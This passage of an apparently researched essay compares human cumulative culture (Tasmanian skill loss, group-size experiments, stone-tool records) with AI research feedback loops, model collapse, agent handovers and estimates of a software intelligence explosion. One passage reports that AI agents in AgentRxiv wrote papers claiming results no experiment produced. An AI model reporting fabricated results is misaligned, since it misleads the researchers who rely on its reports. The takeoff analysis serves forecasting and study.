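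Andersson and Törnberg point out that the Inuit maintained some of the most complex tools of any foragers with far fewer people than Henrich thought the Tasmanians needed. This seems to contradict the theory, but perhaps contact between Inuit groups made up for their small size. Unless researchers measure contact independently, though, a defender of the theory can explain any small population with complex tools by assuming it had more contact with others.

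The positive results also have other possible explanations. Larger societies tend to have specialists, who can master harder crafts because they practise them more, and neither supportive study controlled for this. Better fishing tools could feed more people, so the tools could have caused the larger populations. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Oceania data support Henrich's model at all.

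*Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a later survey and simulation, describes the evidence as mixed and notes that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among foragers. Even where the link is strong, it is little evidence for or against a sudden jump in toolkit size at some critical population size. The study of 40 groups fitted a straight line to the logarithms of population and toolkit size, which can show that the two rise together but not whether there is a jump. Ten or forty groups are also probably too few to find one.

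### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013, Derex, Beugin and colleagues had groups of people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. One tool was simple and earned little, while the other was complex and earned more. Everyone first watched demonstrations of both. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely than larger ones to lose the complex method and settle for the simple one.

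Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) gave learners image-editing and knot-tying tasks, and those with access to more demonstrators maintained a higher level of skill. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) point out in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* that these learners could see how well each of up to five demonstrators had scored, and mostly copied the best one or looked at only one person's work. The experiment by Derex and colleagues also let people choose a single successful person to copy. Larger groups may therefore have helped because learners could find the best member and ignore everyone else.

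Fay and colleagues removed that choice. They asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. In three conditions, each student saw all the planes made by the previous generation in their group (one, two or four) and then made one. Students had the same average time to study each plane in all three conditions. In a fourth condition, students worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

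| What each student could learn from | Change in average flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Only their own earlier planes | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | −0.23 m |

The changes in the groups of two and four were too small to distinguish from no change. Yet these groups started with an advantage, because the best of several first planes usually flew further than a single one. Students in larger groups made less accurate copies, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Having more teachers can therefore lower transmission fidelity. In Enquist and colleagues' model, moving from two cultural parents to four helps a rare trait only if fidelity falls by less than half.

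An earlier paper-plane experiment and a study of folk tales also found no benefit from larger groups. But larger populations did better in experiments where people developed a shared way of communicating and met only one partner at a time. How people meet seems to matter as much as group size.

More contact is not always better. Derex notes that connections between people affect how much information each person gets and how varied it is. If everyone can see the best design so far, they may all copy it and stop exploring alternatives. Partly isolated teams could keep several designs in use and combine them later.

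How much close copying matters also depends on the task. According to Derex, experiments suggest that people can improve simple tools without copying one another's methods closely, if they can work out from the tool itself how to make it. Close copying should matter more for a complicated weave, for example, which is hard to work out from the finished cloth. Tongans lost a weaving technique after European contact, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of women learning this technique that estimated the quantities in Henrich's equation and concluded that skill could plausibly decline if the instructors weren't good enough.

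These experiments compare only a few group sizes over short periods, so they don't reveal whether a threshold exists. They do show that adding people can help or hurt, depending on whether learners can identify the best examples and copy them accurately.

### When culture began to accumulate

Stone tools preserve the longest record of cultural growth. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 ways of making stone tools, using data from 57 sites. Their results suggest that culture started to accumulate in the Middle Pleistocene, a period that opened roughly three-quarters of a million years ago. For comparison, the researchers also counted the steps in tools made by other primates and by untrained people, and in stones that experimenters struck at random. These took between one and six steps, so a longer sequence suggests that its makers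 were building on what others had learned.

| Period | Steps in making a stone tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes the last increase as rapid, which it was by Stone Age standards. The longest known sequence had grown by three steps in 1.2 million years, or one every 400,000 years. It then grew by eleven steps in at most 600,000 years, or at least one every 55,000 years. The pace rose about sevenfold, but each extra step still took about 2,000 generations on average.

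These figures describe the most complex tools, and a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case. If more of the 62 sequences came from the later period, that would exaggerate the increase, though it probably wouldn't explain all of it. People also kept making simple tools. The shortest sequences after 600,000 years ago had only five steps, which an untrained person could manage.

Other researchers date the beginning differently. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began making stone tools that are very hard to learn to make by observation alone. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, see no tipping point in the 1.5 million years when people made Acheulean stone hand axes, but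 identify one about 45,000 years ago, when cave art, ornaments and antler tools spread across Europe. These dates partly reflect different definitions, because a culture can begin to accumulate long before it produces art.

A culture can also preserve a skill for a very long time without improving it much. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early stone-tool tradition, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had ever lost the ability to make stone tools. If the knowledge was passed down unbroken, people could transmit a simple skill reliably long before their tools became much more complex. But making the early tools took no more steps than an untrained person can discover, so people might have lost and reinvented the skill many times without leaving a visible gap.

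### Population density and modern behaviour

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) proposed that population density explains why art, ornaments and complex tools became common at different times in different regions. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the study used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the density Europe had when this change began there, then compared those dates with the archaeological record. Some regions did not fit, which Powell and colleagues attributed to the coarseness of the genetic estimates.

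More detailed genetic estimates suggest that complex behaviour appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population was at its lowest. Such estimates are uncertain, so they don't rule out a link between population size and complex behaviour, but they remove much of the original evidence for one.

Even a good match would not have shown that culture as a whole has a critical density. In the model behind the study, skill should increase whenever the population grows. A growing population would also pass the critical sizes for different skills one after another, so its toolkit would expand gradually. Powell and colleagues suggested that better skills might allow denser populations, which would make the process self-amplifying. But they left that feedback out of their simulations, so the match could not test it.

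### Why the record can mislead about speed

The 62 sequences span 3.3 million years, or about one every 53,000 years on average. With gaps that long, gradual growth over 50,000 years can look like a sudden step between one site and the next, just as a change within a single lifetime would.

Dating errors have the opposite effect, making an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose people in one region adopted a complex technique within a thousand years, but each site's date could be wrong by 20,000 years either way. Some of the older, simpler sites would appear younger than some of the complex ones, and the change would seem to take up to 40,000 years. Combining regions that changed abruptly at different times would also make the overall record look gradual.

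The oldest artifact found is rarely the first of its kind. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the gaps between the dates of known sites to estimate that people began deliberately making flaked stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest tools in Paige and Perreault's data. The estimate is uncertain because the site dates have wide margins of error.

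Uneven preservation can also create a false beginning. Stone, antler and cave paintings last, but most wood, fibre and leather rots, and speech leaves no trace. If people who had long made fine wooden tools switched to antler, archaeologists would see a new technology appear suddenly. In Tasmania, the same problem could hide an abrupt loss, because archaeologists could not tell if the islanders had stopped making nets within a generation.

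Small samples can make an ending look more sudden than it was. If bone tools at Rocky Cape had continued to decline at their earlier rate, they would still have made up about 5 percent of all tools 3,500 years ago. An excavation that recovered 60 tools from that time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no bone tools. The absence of bone tools from the whole island for the next three thousand years can't be due to chance, but the last one may have been made later than the last one found.

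There is good archaeological evidence that human technology accelerated greatly and that populations lost some skills after becoming isolated, but little evidence that either change was a sudden jump. The best-documented changes took thousands of years or more, and gaps between finds could make a gradual change look sudden. Slow change is still compatible with a smooth threshold.

Derex mentions a proposal that some animals also accumulate improvements, and that human culture differs in that it can go on producing new things without limit. This would make a threshold even harder to date. A culture with a high limit and one with no limit would look alike for a long time, so the decisive change might leave no trace when it happened.

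### Finds that would settle the question

*Complexity and technological evolution* concludes that no existing dataset can properly test whether technology tends to become more complex. Researchers have reconstructed family trees for arrowheads, canoes and bicycles, but these contain no direct information about complexity. To test for a sudden take-off, archaeologists would need to count the steps in making each of a series of related tools from one region, found in layers dated to within a few centuries. Tools from 800,000 to 400,000 years ago would be the most useful. If the number of steps rose sharply within a few centuries and stayed high, that would be strong evidence of a jump, particularly if wooden tools from the same layers changed at the same time.

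For Tasmania, the most valuable find would be a waterlogged site with wood, fibre and leather from before and after the sea cut the island off. It could show whether the islanders had ever made nets, boomerangs and fitted clothing, and how long they kept making each. Henrich has also proposed that experimenters measure how hard different tools are to learn to make. If beginners found bone points easier to copy than the baskets and canoes that the islanders continued to make, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

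## How far human culture is a guide to AI research

Archaeologists may never date the start of human cumulative culture precisely, but its effects have been enormous. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that our ancestors' brains have more than tripled in size since then. Chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones, so the difference in achievement is much larger than the difference in brain size. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes how some people extend this to AI, arguing that if a fairly small change in the brain made such a difference, a fairly small improvement in AI systems might do the same.

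### From apes to humans

Christiano replies that evolution was barely selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee has little use for science, and passing on knowledge helps the group far more than the individual who shares it. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up culture may have given them no advantage. He thinks evolution improves the traits it selects for smoothly, while other traits can change very fast. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so it should rise without a jump. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late. His algebra improves abruptly because physics has prepared him for it, while his physics improves at its usual pace.

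In the Cultural Brain model, selection rewards social learning, and a take-off can still follow. This suggests an answer to Christiano, because it means that selecting for an ability does not rule out a take-off. But the simulated take-off comes from feedback that builds up over many generations, and Christiano accepts that progress can accelerate. The take-off also depends on large brains being hard to sustain and lives being short, which makes it worthwhile to spread discoveries across many individuals. AI developers can instead enlarge a single model or train it for longer.

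The original difference between apes and humans may have been small. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulated a chain of learners who estimate the odds of three outcomes. Each learner makes one observation, updates the estimate it inherited and passes the result on through a channel with a limited number of bits. Below about six bits, social learning is worse than learning alone, because the garbled message misleads the next learner. Above that level, a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps accumulating over 20 generations or stalls. Beyond about nine bits, extra capacity adds almost nothing. This supports the first half of the ape argument, since a slight gain in communication can have a large effect. But the curve is continuous, so a gradual improvement in communication would still produce a gradual, if rapid,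 rise in what the chain learns.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also questions whether developers will avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for a long time, and a company that trains for whatever is easiest to measure could neglect an important ability. If the missing idea makes better use of computing power, the jump grows the longer the idea goes unnoticed, because more computing power is available when someone finds it. The essay gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. But that standard is stricter than Christiano's argument requires, since it is enough for competing developers to find most such improvements soon after they become possible.

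A different objection is that the human take-off had a cause that AI lacks. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that each animal starts learning from scratch and dies after billions of learning steps, all in the time evolution takes a single step. Culture let humans pass on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost. Developers don't train AI in a way that repeatedly discards what it has learned, so they can't get the same gain. The closest equivalent may be an AI agent that works on a problem for days and loses most of what it learned when the session ends. Keeping that experience could bring a large one-off improvement.

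### Matching the parts

The cultural models may be more useful than the comparison with apes if their parts correspond to parts of AI research. Transmission fidelity corresponds to the share of a finding's benefit that reaches the next model, which is Burtsev's operational closure. The match fails for finished skills, because a company can copy a model file exactly, and a skill stored in it can't be lost when the last expert dies. In Enquist and colleagues' model, a trait copied with perfect fidelity can persist with only one cultural parent. AI research loses knowledge earlier, at the stage where somebody has to notice a result, check it and build it into the next training run.

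Henrich's learners correspond to copies of a model, and the number of copies depends on the supply of chips. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies immediately, whereas a new source of food takes generations to enlarge a human population. But extra learners help in Henrich's equation only because their results vary and a few do unusually well. Multiplying the number of learners by ten adds 2.3β to the change in skill per generation, where β measures the spread of results. If copies vary only a quarter as much as people, ten times as many copies would add only a quarter as much as ten times as many people.

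Some evidence suggests that AI agents lack variety. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared them with human entrants in machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found that the agents turned to refining one approach sooner. A company could counteract this by mixing models or assigning them different approaches, but simply running more copies may achieve little.

The growing difficulty of learning that Mesoudi describes corresponds only partly to the growing difficulty of research. His learners reach a ceiling because every generation has to relearn what the last one knew. An AI company trains a model once, and every copy starts with what it learned. New discoveries can still become harder to find, however easily AI learns the old ones. Human reviewers also still need years of study, so they could reach Mesoudi's ceiling even if the AI systems do not.

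AI research may also avoid the start-up barrier that Boyd and Richerson found. The first human imitators had almost nobody worth copying, and the simulations in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* likewise need a minimum starting level of individual and social learning. Language models are trained on a vast written culture, which should help them invent as well as copy. In the simulations of *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), populations built the largest repertoires when they had both social learning and knowledge that guided their choice of what to try. But AI could still face a different barrier if its findings were too unreliable for other systems to build on.

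For now, people can correct errors that AI systems would pass on and bring back ideas that the systems have dropped. An AI company is therefore more like an island with regular visitors than like isolated Tasmania. The comparison with Tasmania will fit better if people withdraw from the research.

### Training on machine output

The closest match to a culture losing skills is model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real text reduced the first model's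 perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations that saw none of the original text. When each generation also received a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Rare information disappears first, much as a rare skill does in a small population. If a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each model writes a thousand sentences for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, the successor can't recover it without another source.

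Later work showed that this outcome depends on discarding the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors level off if developers add each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Real data then makes up a shrinking share of the total, falling to a tenth after nine generations if each one adds as much text as the original contained. *Position* (2025) argues that a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary.

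*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data becomes vanishingly small. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. That paper compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of purely real data, so a model can count as collapsed without getting worse from one generation to the next. Errors that grow every generation would be much more damaging to self-amplification than a fixed loss in performance.

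Collecting new real data in every round also helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that this prevents collapse if the developer gives the new data enough weight in training. AI research produces such data whenever an experiment shows whether a new method works. Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect the research loop to fail, at least where companies can test results easily. It is a greater danger in work that is hard to check, such as choosing which research questions matter.

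An experiment in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) shows how much checking matters. Small language models solved mathematics problems and judged one another's solutions. Solutions entered a shared memory only if every other model approved them, and the models then trained on the best ones. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the model, and mixed groups improved more than groups of similar models.

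Across the four models, the average score rose from 41.5 to 54.8 percent. When Zhuang removed the approval step, the average ended at 37.8 percent, below the starting score. Unchecked sharing was thus worse than no sharing, as it was in Prystawski and colleagues' chains at low capacity.

### Groups of language models

AI agents can also build on earlier research. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) asked agents to write 40 papers on better ways of prompting a weaker model to solve 500 mathematics problems. Agents with access to earlier agents' papers raised the model's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.2 percent. Those that could read only human papers stalled below 74 percent after writing about ten of their own.

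Three groups of agents working in parallel and sharing their papers reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while a single group needed 23. The three groups finished at 79.8 percent after 120 papers, at three times the cost of the single group. They solved only eight more problems out of 500 than the single group did, a difference that could be chance. Adding researchers sped up progress but did not clearly raise the final score.

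Schmidgall and Moor also had to check the code and output behind each result by hand, because some papers reported results that no experiment had produced. The discoveries improved the weaker model rather than the agents doing the research. The experiment therefore shows accumulation but not self-amplification.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to a closed loop, because its agents modify the tools they use for programming. When they shared experience, the best agent combined work from 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 in a system that kept its lines of development separate. Sharing preserved useful changes even when the line that produced them ended.

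In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much knowledge such sharing loses. The experiment used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5. In a chain of eight agents, each played one game, or "life", and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything.

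All six language models tested learned less in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent had gained from experience. For four of the models, eight generations achieved about as much as one agent did in four lives. Further tests showed where the loss occurred. The table gives the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four lives, for the ten games in which it lost most.

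| What the agent had to work from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier life | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record of another agent's experience did as well as an agent that had the experience itself. Human teachers can't pass on their experience this completely. When agents passed on notes instead, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and instructions to write better notes recovered little of it.

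The notes also show why the chain fell short. Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes retained a correct fact 89 percent of the time but added a missing one only 14 percent of the time. If those rates stayed constant, the share of correct facts would settle at about 56 percent, where losses equal additions. The actual share levelled off at about 50 percent. Cultural models predict this kind of ceiling, although better access to records would raise it.

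The loss was greatest in games that a model could only just work out. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in the games it solved within two lives, but about one point in those it solved after four lives or never solved. Research often involves such problems, so handovers could waste a good deal of research effort. But Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

Chains of people may do better. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which eight people played unfamiliar video games one after another, leaving messages for the next player. The chains learned about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But players in the chains could pass on a successful route, whereas Liu changed the starting situation each time, so the results are not directly comparable.

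A further experiment suggests that starting a culture takes more ability than joining one. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms, the other knew the remedies, and every character they exchanged used up time. Strong models invented compact languages if they could discuss their performance between rounds. Weaker models failed to invent one, but could learn an existing language by watching others use it. If research skills spread in the same way, a single system that became able to develop them could pass them on to weaker ones.

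### Which lessons transfer

The best-supported lesson from human culture is that groups accumulate knowledge only if they select good results and retain them. The critical population sizes for humans don't apply to AI, because copies of a model vary less than people and can inherit complete records. Human technology took thousands of years to develop, but that timescale doesn't apply either, since AI systems don't have to wait for a new generation to grow up. It is still an open question whether AI research has two stable states, as imitation does in Boyd and Richerson's model.

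An AI company could test this by having agents improve the training of their successors. The successors would do the next round of research, with the same computing power and no human help. Different groups of agents would pass on different shares of their findings, and the company would measure how much each gain in research ability contributed to the next.

As a control, one set of groups should pass on findings chosen at random rather than the best ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) explains why, using an earlier study of cooperation over ten generations. In that study, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The study couldn't rule out that this happened because the models tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction, whichever agents survived.

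If the loop has a smooth threshold, gains should shrink from round to round in groups that pass on few findings and grow in groups that pass on many, and groups just below and just above the threshold should differ only slightly. To look for two stable states, the company would start some groups with a large stock of findings by earlier AI systems and others with none, keeping all other conditions the same. If only the groups that started with findings kept improving, AI research would have a start-up barrier.

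## Whether research returns are high enough to sustain acceleration

Until an AI company runs that experiment, researchers have to estimate loop strength from the history of research, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once. If effort doubles and efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

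After full automation, if the stock of chips is fixed, the loop strength equals r, because each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, r is 0.63 if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.71 if it takes one and a half times as many.

### Estimates from past research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

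growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much the pace rises when more people work at once. The returns to research, r, are λ/β. When growth is steady, effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If research is fully automated and the number of chips is fixed, effort is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

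| Field | Estimated r | Measure of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Output from given labour and capital |
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | Computation needed for a given playing strength |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Speed of solving optimisation problems |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computation needed to train an image recogniser |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Experience needed to learn by trial and error |
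| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Speed of checking whether logical conditions can all hold |

Computer chess has the best data, because Stockfish's developers record how much each update improves its play and how many tests they run each day. The estimate of r from this data is below one, but its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this weak evidence against a runaway loop, if AI research resembles work on chess programs.

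For the other four software fields, the researchers had only one average rate of improvement each, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. All four central estimates of r are above one, but none significantly. The 90 percent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. According to Eth and Davidson, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

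### Why the estimates are unreliable

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort can be badly misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests, a measure of research effort, grew by 23 percent, which gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the whole record and got 0.83, about a third of that. Dividing the rates works only when growth is steady. If r is 0.83, effort growing at 23 percent a year can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have sustained. Its record also includes a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

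Deciding whose research effort to count is also hard. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If research staff at the leading companies also triple, r is 1. But if the companies rely on ideas from universities, and research staff across the whole field only double, r is 1.6. Ignoring outside research makes r look too low when it grows more slowly than the companies' own. In the US economy, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the data provide only weak evidence that one influenced the other.

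Leaving out computing power has the opposite effect. Counting only authors attributes all the progress to people, even though they have also had ever more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour contributes a third of research effort and chips the rest, adding AI researchers without adding chips has only a third of the effect. The computer vision estimate would fall from 1.4 to about 0.5, and only the estimate for SAT solvers would stay above one. Researchers have not settled whether extra labour can make up for scarce chips at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data from four AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

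Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The simple version of the loop depends on reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers, but the computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training. A value of one is therefore not an exact threshold in that field.

### Adjusting the estimates for full automation

Eth and Davidson raise the computer vision figure because it leaves out improvements after a model's initial training and most gains in what models can do. Each omission might double r, so they put it at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. Progress could be rapid even if r is below one. If software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

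*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes similar adjustments one at a time.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
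| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments nearly cancel. Without the adjustment for improvements after initial training, the final figure would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that progress has about a 60 percent chance of accelerating after full automation. That probability follows directly from the range they chose, so it reflects their judgement and is not further evidence.

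Davidson and Houlden's forecast also depends on how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start. They assume a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. One of their methods separately estimates the effects of having 30 times as many researchers and of having researchers think 30 times faster. The extra researchers raise the pace only 2.8-fold, because they partly duplicate one another's work, while faster thinking raises it 5.5-fold. Together they give a factor of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

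The remaining main input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They then guess how much better than human learning an algorithm could be, which brings the total improvement to between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold. This equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

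| Progress from software alone, in years at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The simulations assume that no human checks slow the research. They also assume that computing power stays constant, so more chips would add further progress.

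In their median case, passing the threshold adds little to the speed of progress. The eightfold speed-up at first shortens software's doubling time from three months to about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and their median assumption about how well researchers work in parallel, each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. This acceleration ends when r falls to one, a sixth of the way to the limits. An observer would notice the start of full automation much more easily than the acceleration that followed.

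### A calibration for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current loop, in which people still do much of the research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and comparisons of models trained with different amounts of computation suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

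For acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort, so each point has to raise effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would need to have made Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, as a baseline. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Seven points then raise research effort by a factor of about 1.86 instead of 3. On a logarithmic scale, that is 56 percent of the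 required increase, so loop strength is about 0.56.

This result depends heavily on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training. The earlier 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates cover all of training, and the tenfold one comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table varies only the pace of algorithmic progress. Its last column assumes an uplift of two, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

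| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research, r | Loop strength with fourfold uplift | Loop strength with twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With fourfold uplift, loop strength exceeds one if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth fall on both sides of that rate, so we can't conclude from the calibration that today's loop is below the threshold.

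The highest value may be too high, though. Under the calibration, a 16-point gain corresponds to about a twelvefold increase in training computation, algorithmic efficiency, or the two combined. More than a year passed between the two Claude models, so tenfold yearly growth in efficiency would account for almost the entire gain, leaving little for the growth in training computation. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold as companies began to run many coding agents. If it grew fivefold, loop strength in the tenfold case would be 0.81.

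The calibration also estimates r by dividing growth rates, the shortcut that overstated the chess figure almost threefold. Cunningham and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that AI algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate. If the error were as large as it was for chess, the 0.56 estimate would fall to about 0.2.

There is evidence that recent algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, with pretraining efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the measured progress might therefore stop if training runs stopped growing. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

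### How much each gain in capability helps research

The fourfold uplift is probably too high. It comes from staff estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research, which also depends on experiments. If labour contributes a third of research effort, making every worker four times as productive raises the total by only about 60 percent. Each ECI point then adds about 3 percent, and loop strength is 0.19.

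On the other hand, an average over 16 points can obscure a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that could do almost nothing useful for them. Suppose the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points. Each of those points would then bring a gain of about 19 percent. Even with algorithmic efficiency only tripling every year, loop strength would now be 1.13, which is above the threshold, although the value based on the 16-point average is below it.

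The value of an ECI point can also be estimated from research spending. If a company divides its money efficiently, an input's share of that spending shows how much research output depends on it. Older studies imply that making a model one ECI point better is worth as much as running roughly 16 to 35 percent more copies of it. At the top of that range, the loop would sustain itself once about half of research spending went to running AI researchers, but at the bottom it would fall just short even if the whole budget did.

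The companies have not published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That fraction must have started very small, so it could still be small despite the increase.

### Loops through chips and investment

Davidson and colleagues model two feedback loops other than the software loop: advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research.

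Suppose a one-unit gain in software leads to a further 0.8 units in software, and a one-unit gain in chip design leads to a further 0.5 units in chip design. Both loops would fade alone, because they fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.5. But better software also helps to design chips, and better chips help software research. The combined system passes the threshold if the product of these two cross-effects is greater than the product of the shortfalls, which is 0.1. Cross-effects of 0.4 and 0.3 would be enough, since their product is 0.12.

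Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation described earlier, which reaches a singularity within six years, to trends in AI progress. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if AI automates further tasks fast enough. The result makes it more plausible that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal.

Investment could also close the gap before full automation. With a loop strength of 0.56 in software, investment could supply the remaining 0.44 if each ECI point led companies to spend about 7 percent more on training chips. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, which makes an effect of that size plausible. But better models cause only part of this growth, and companies pay for much of their computing power with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the one in software.

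### Data that would settle the question

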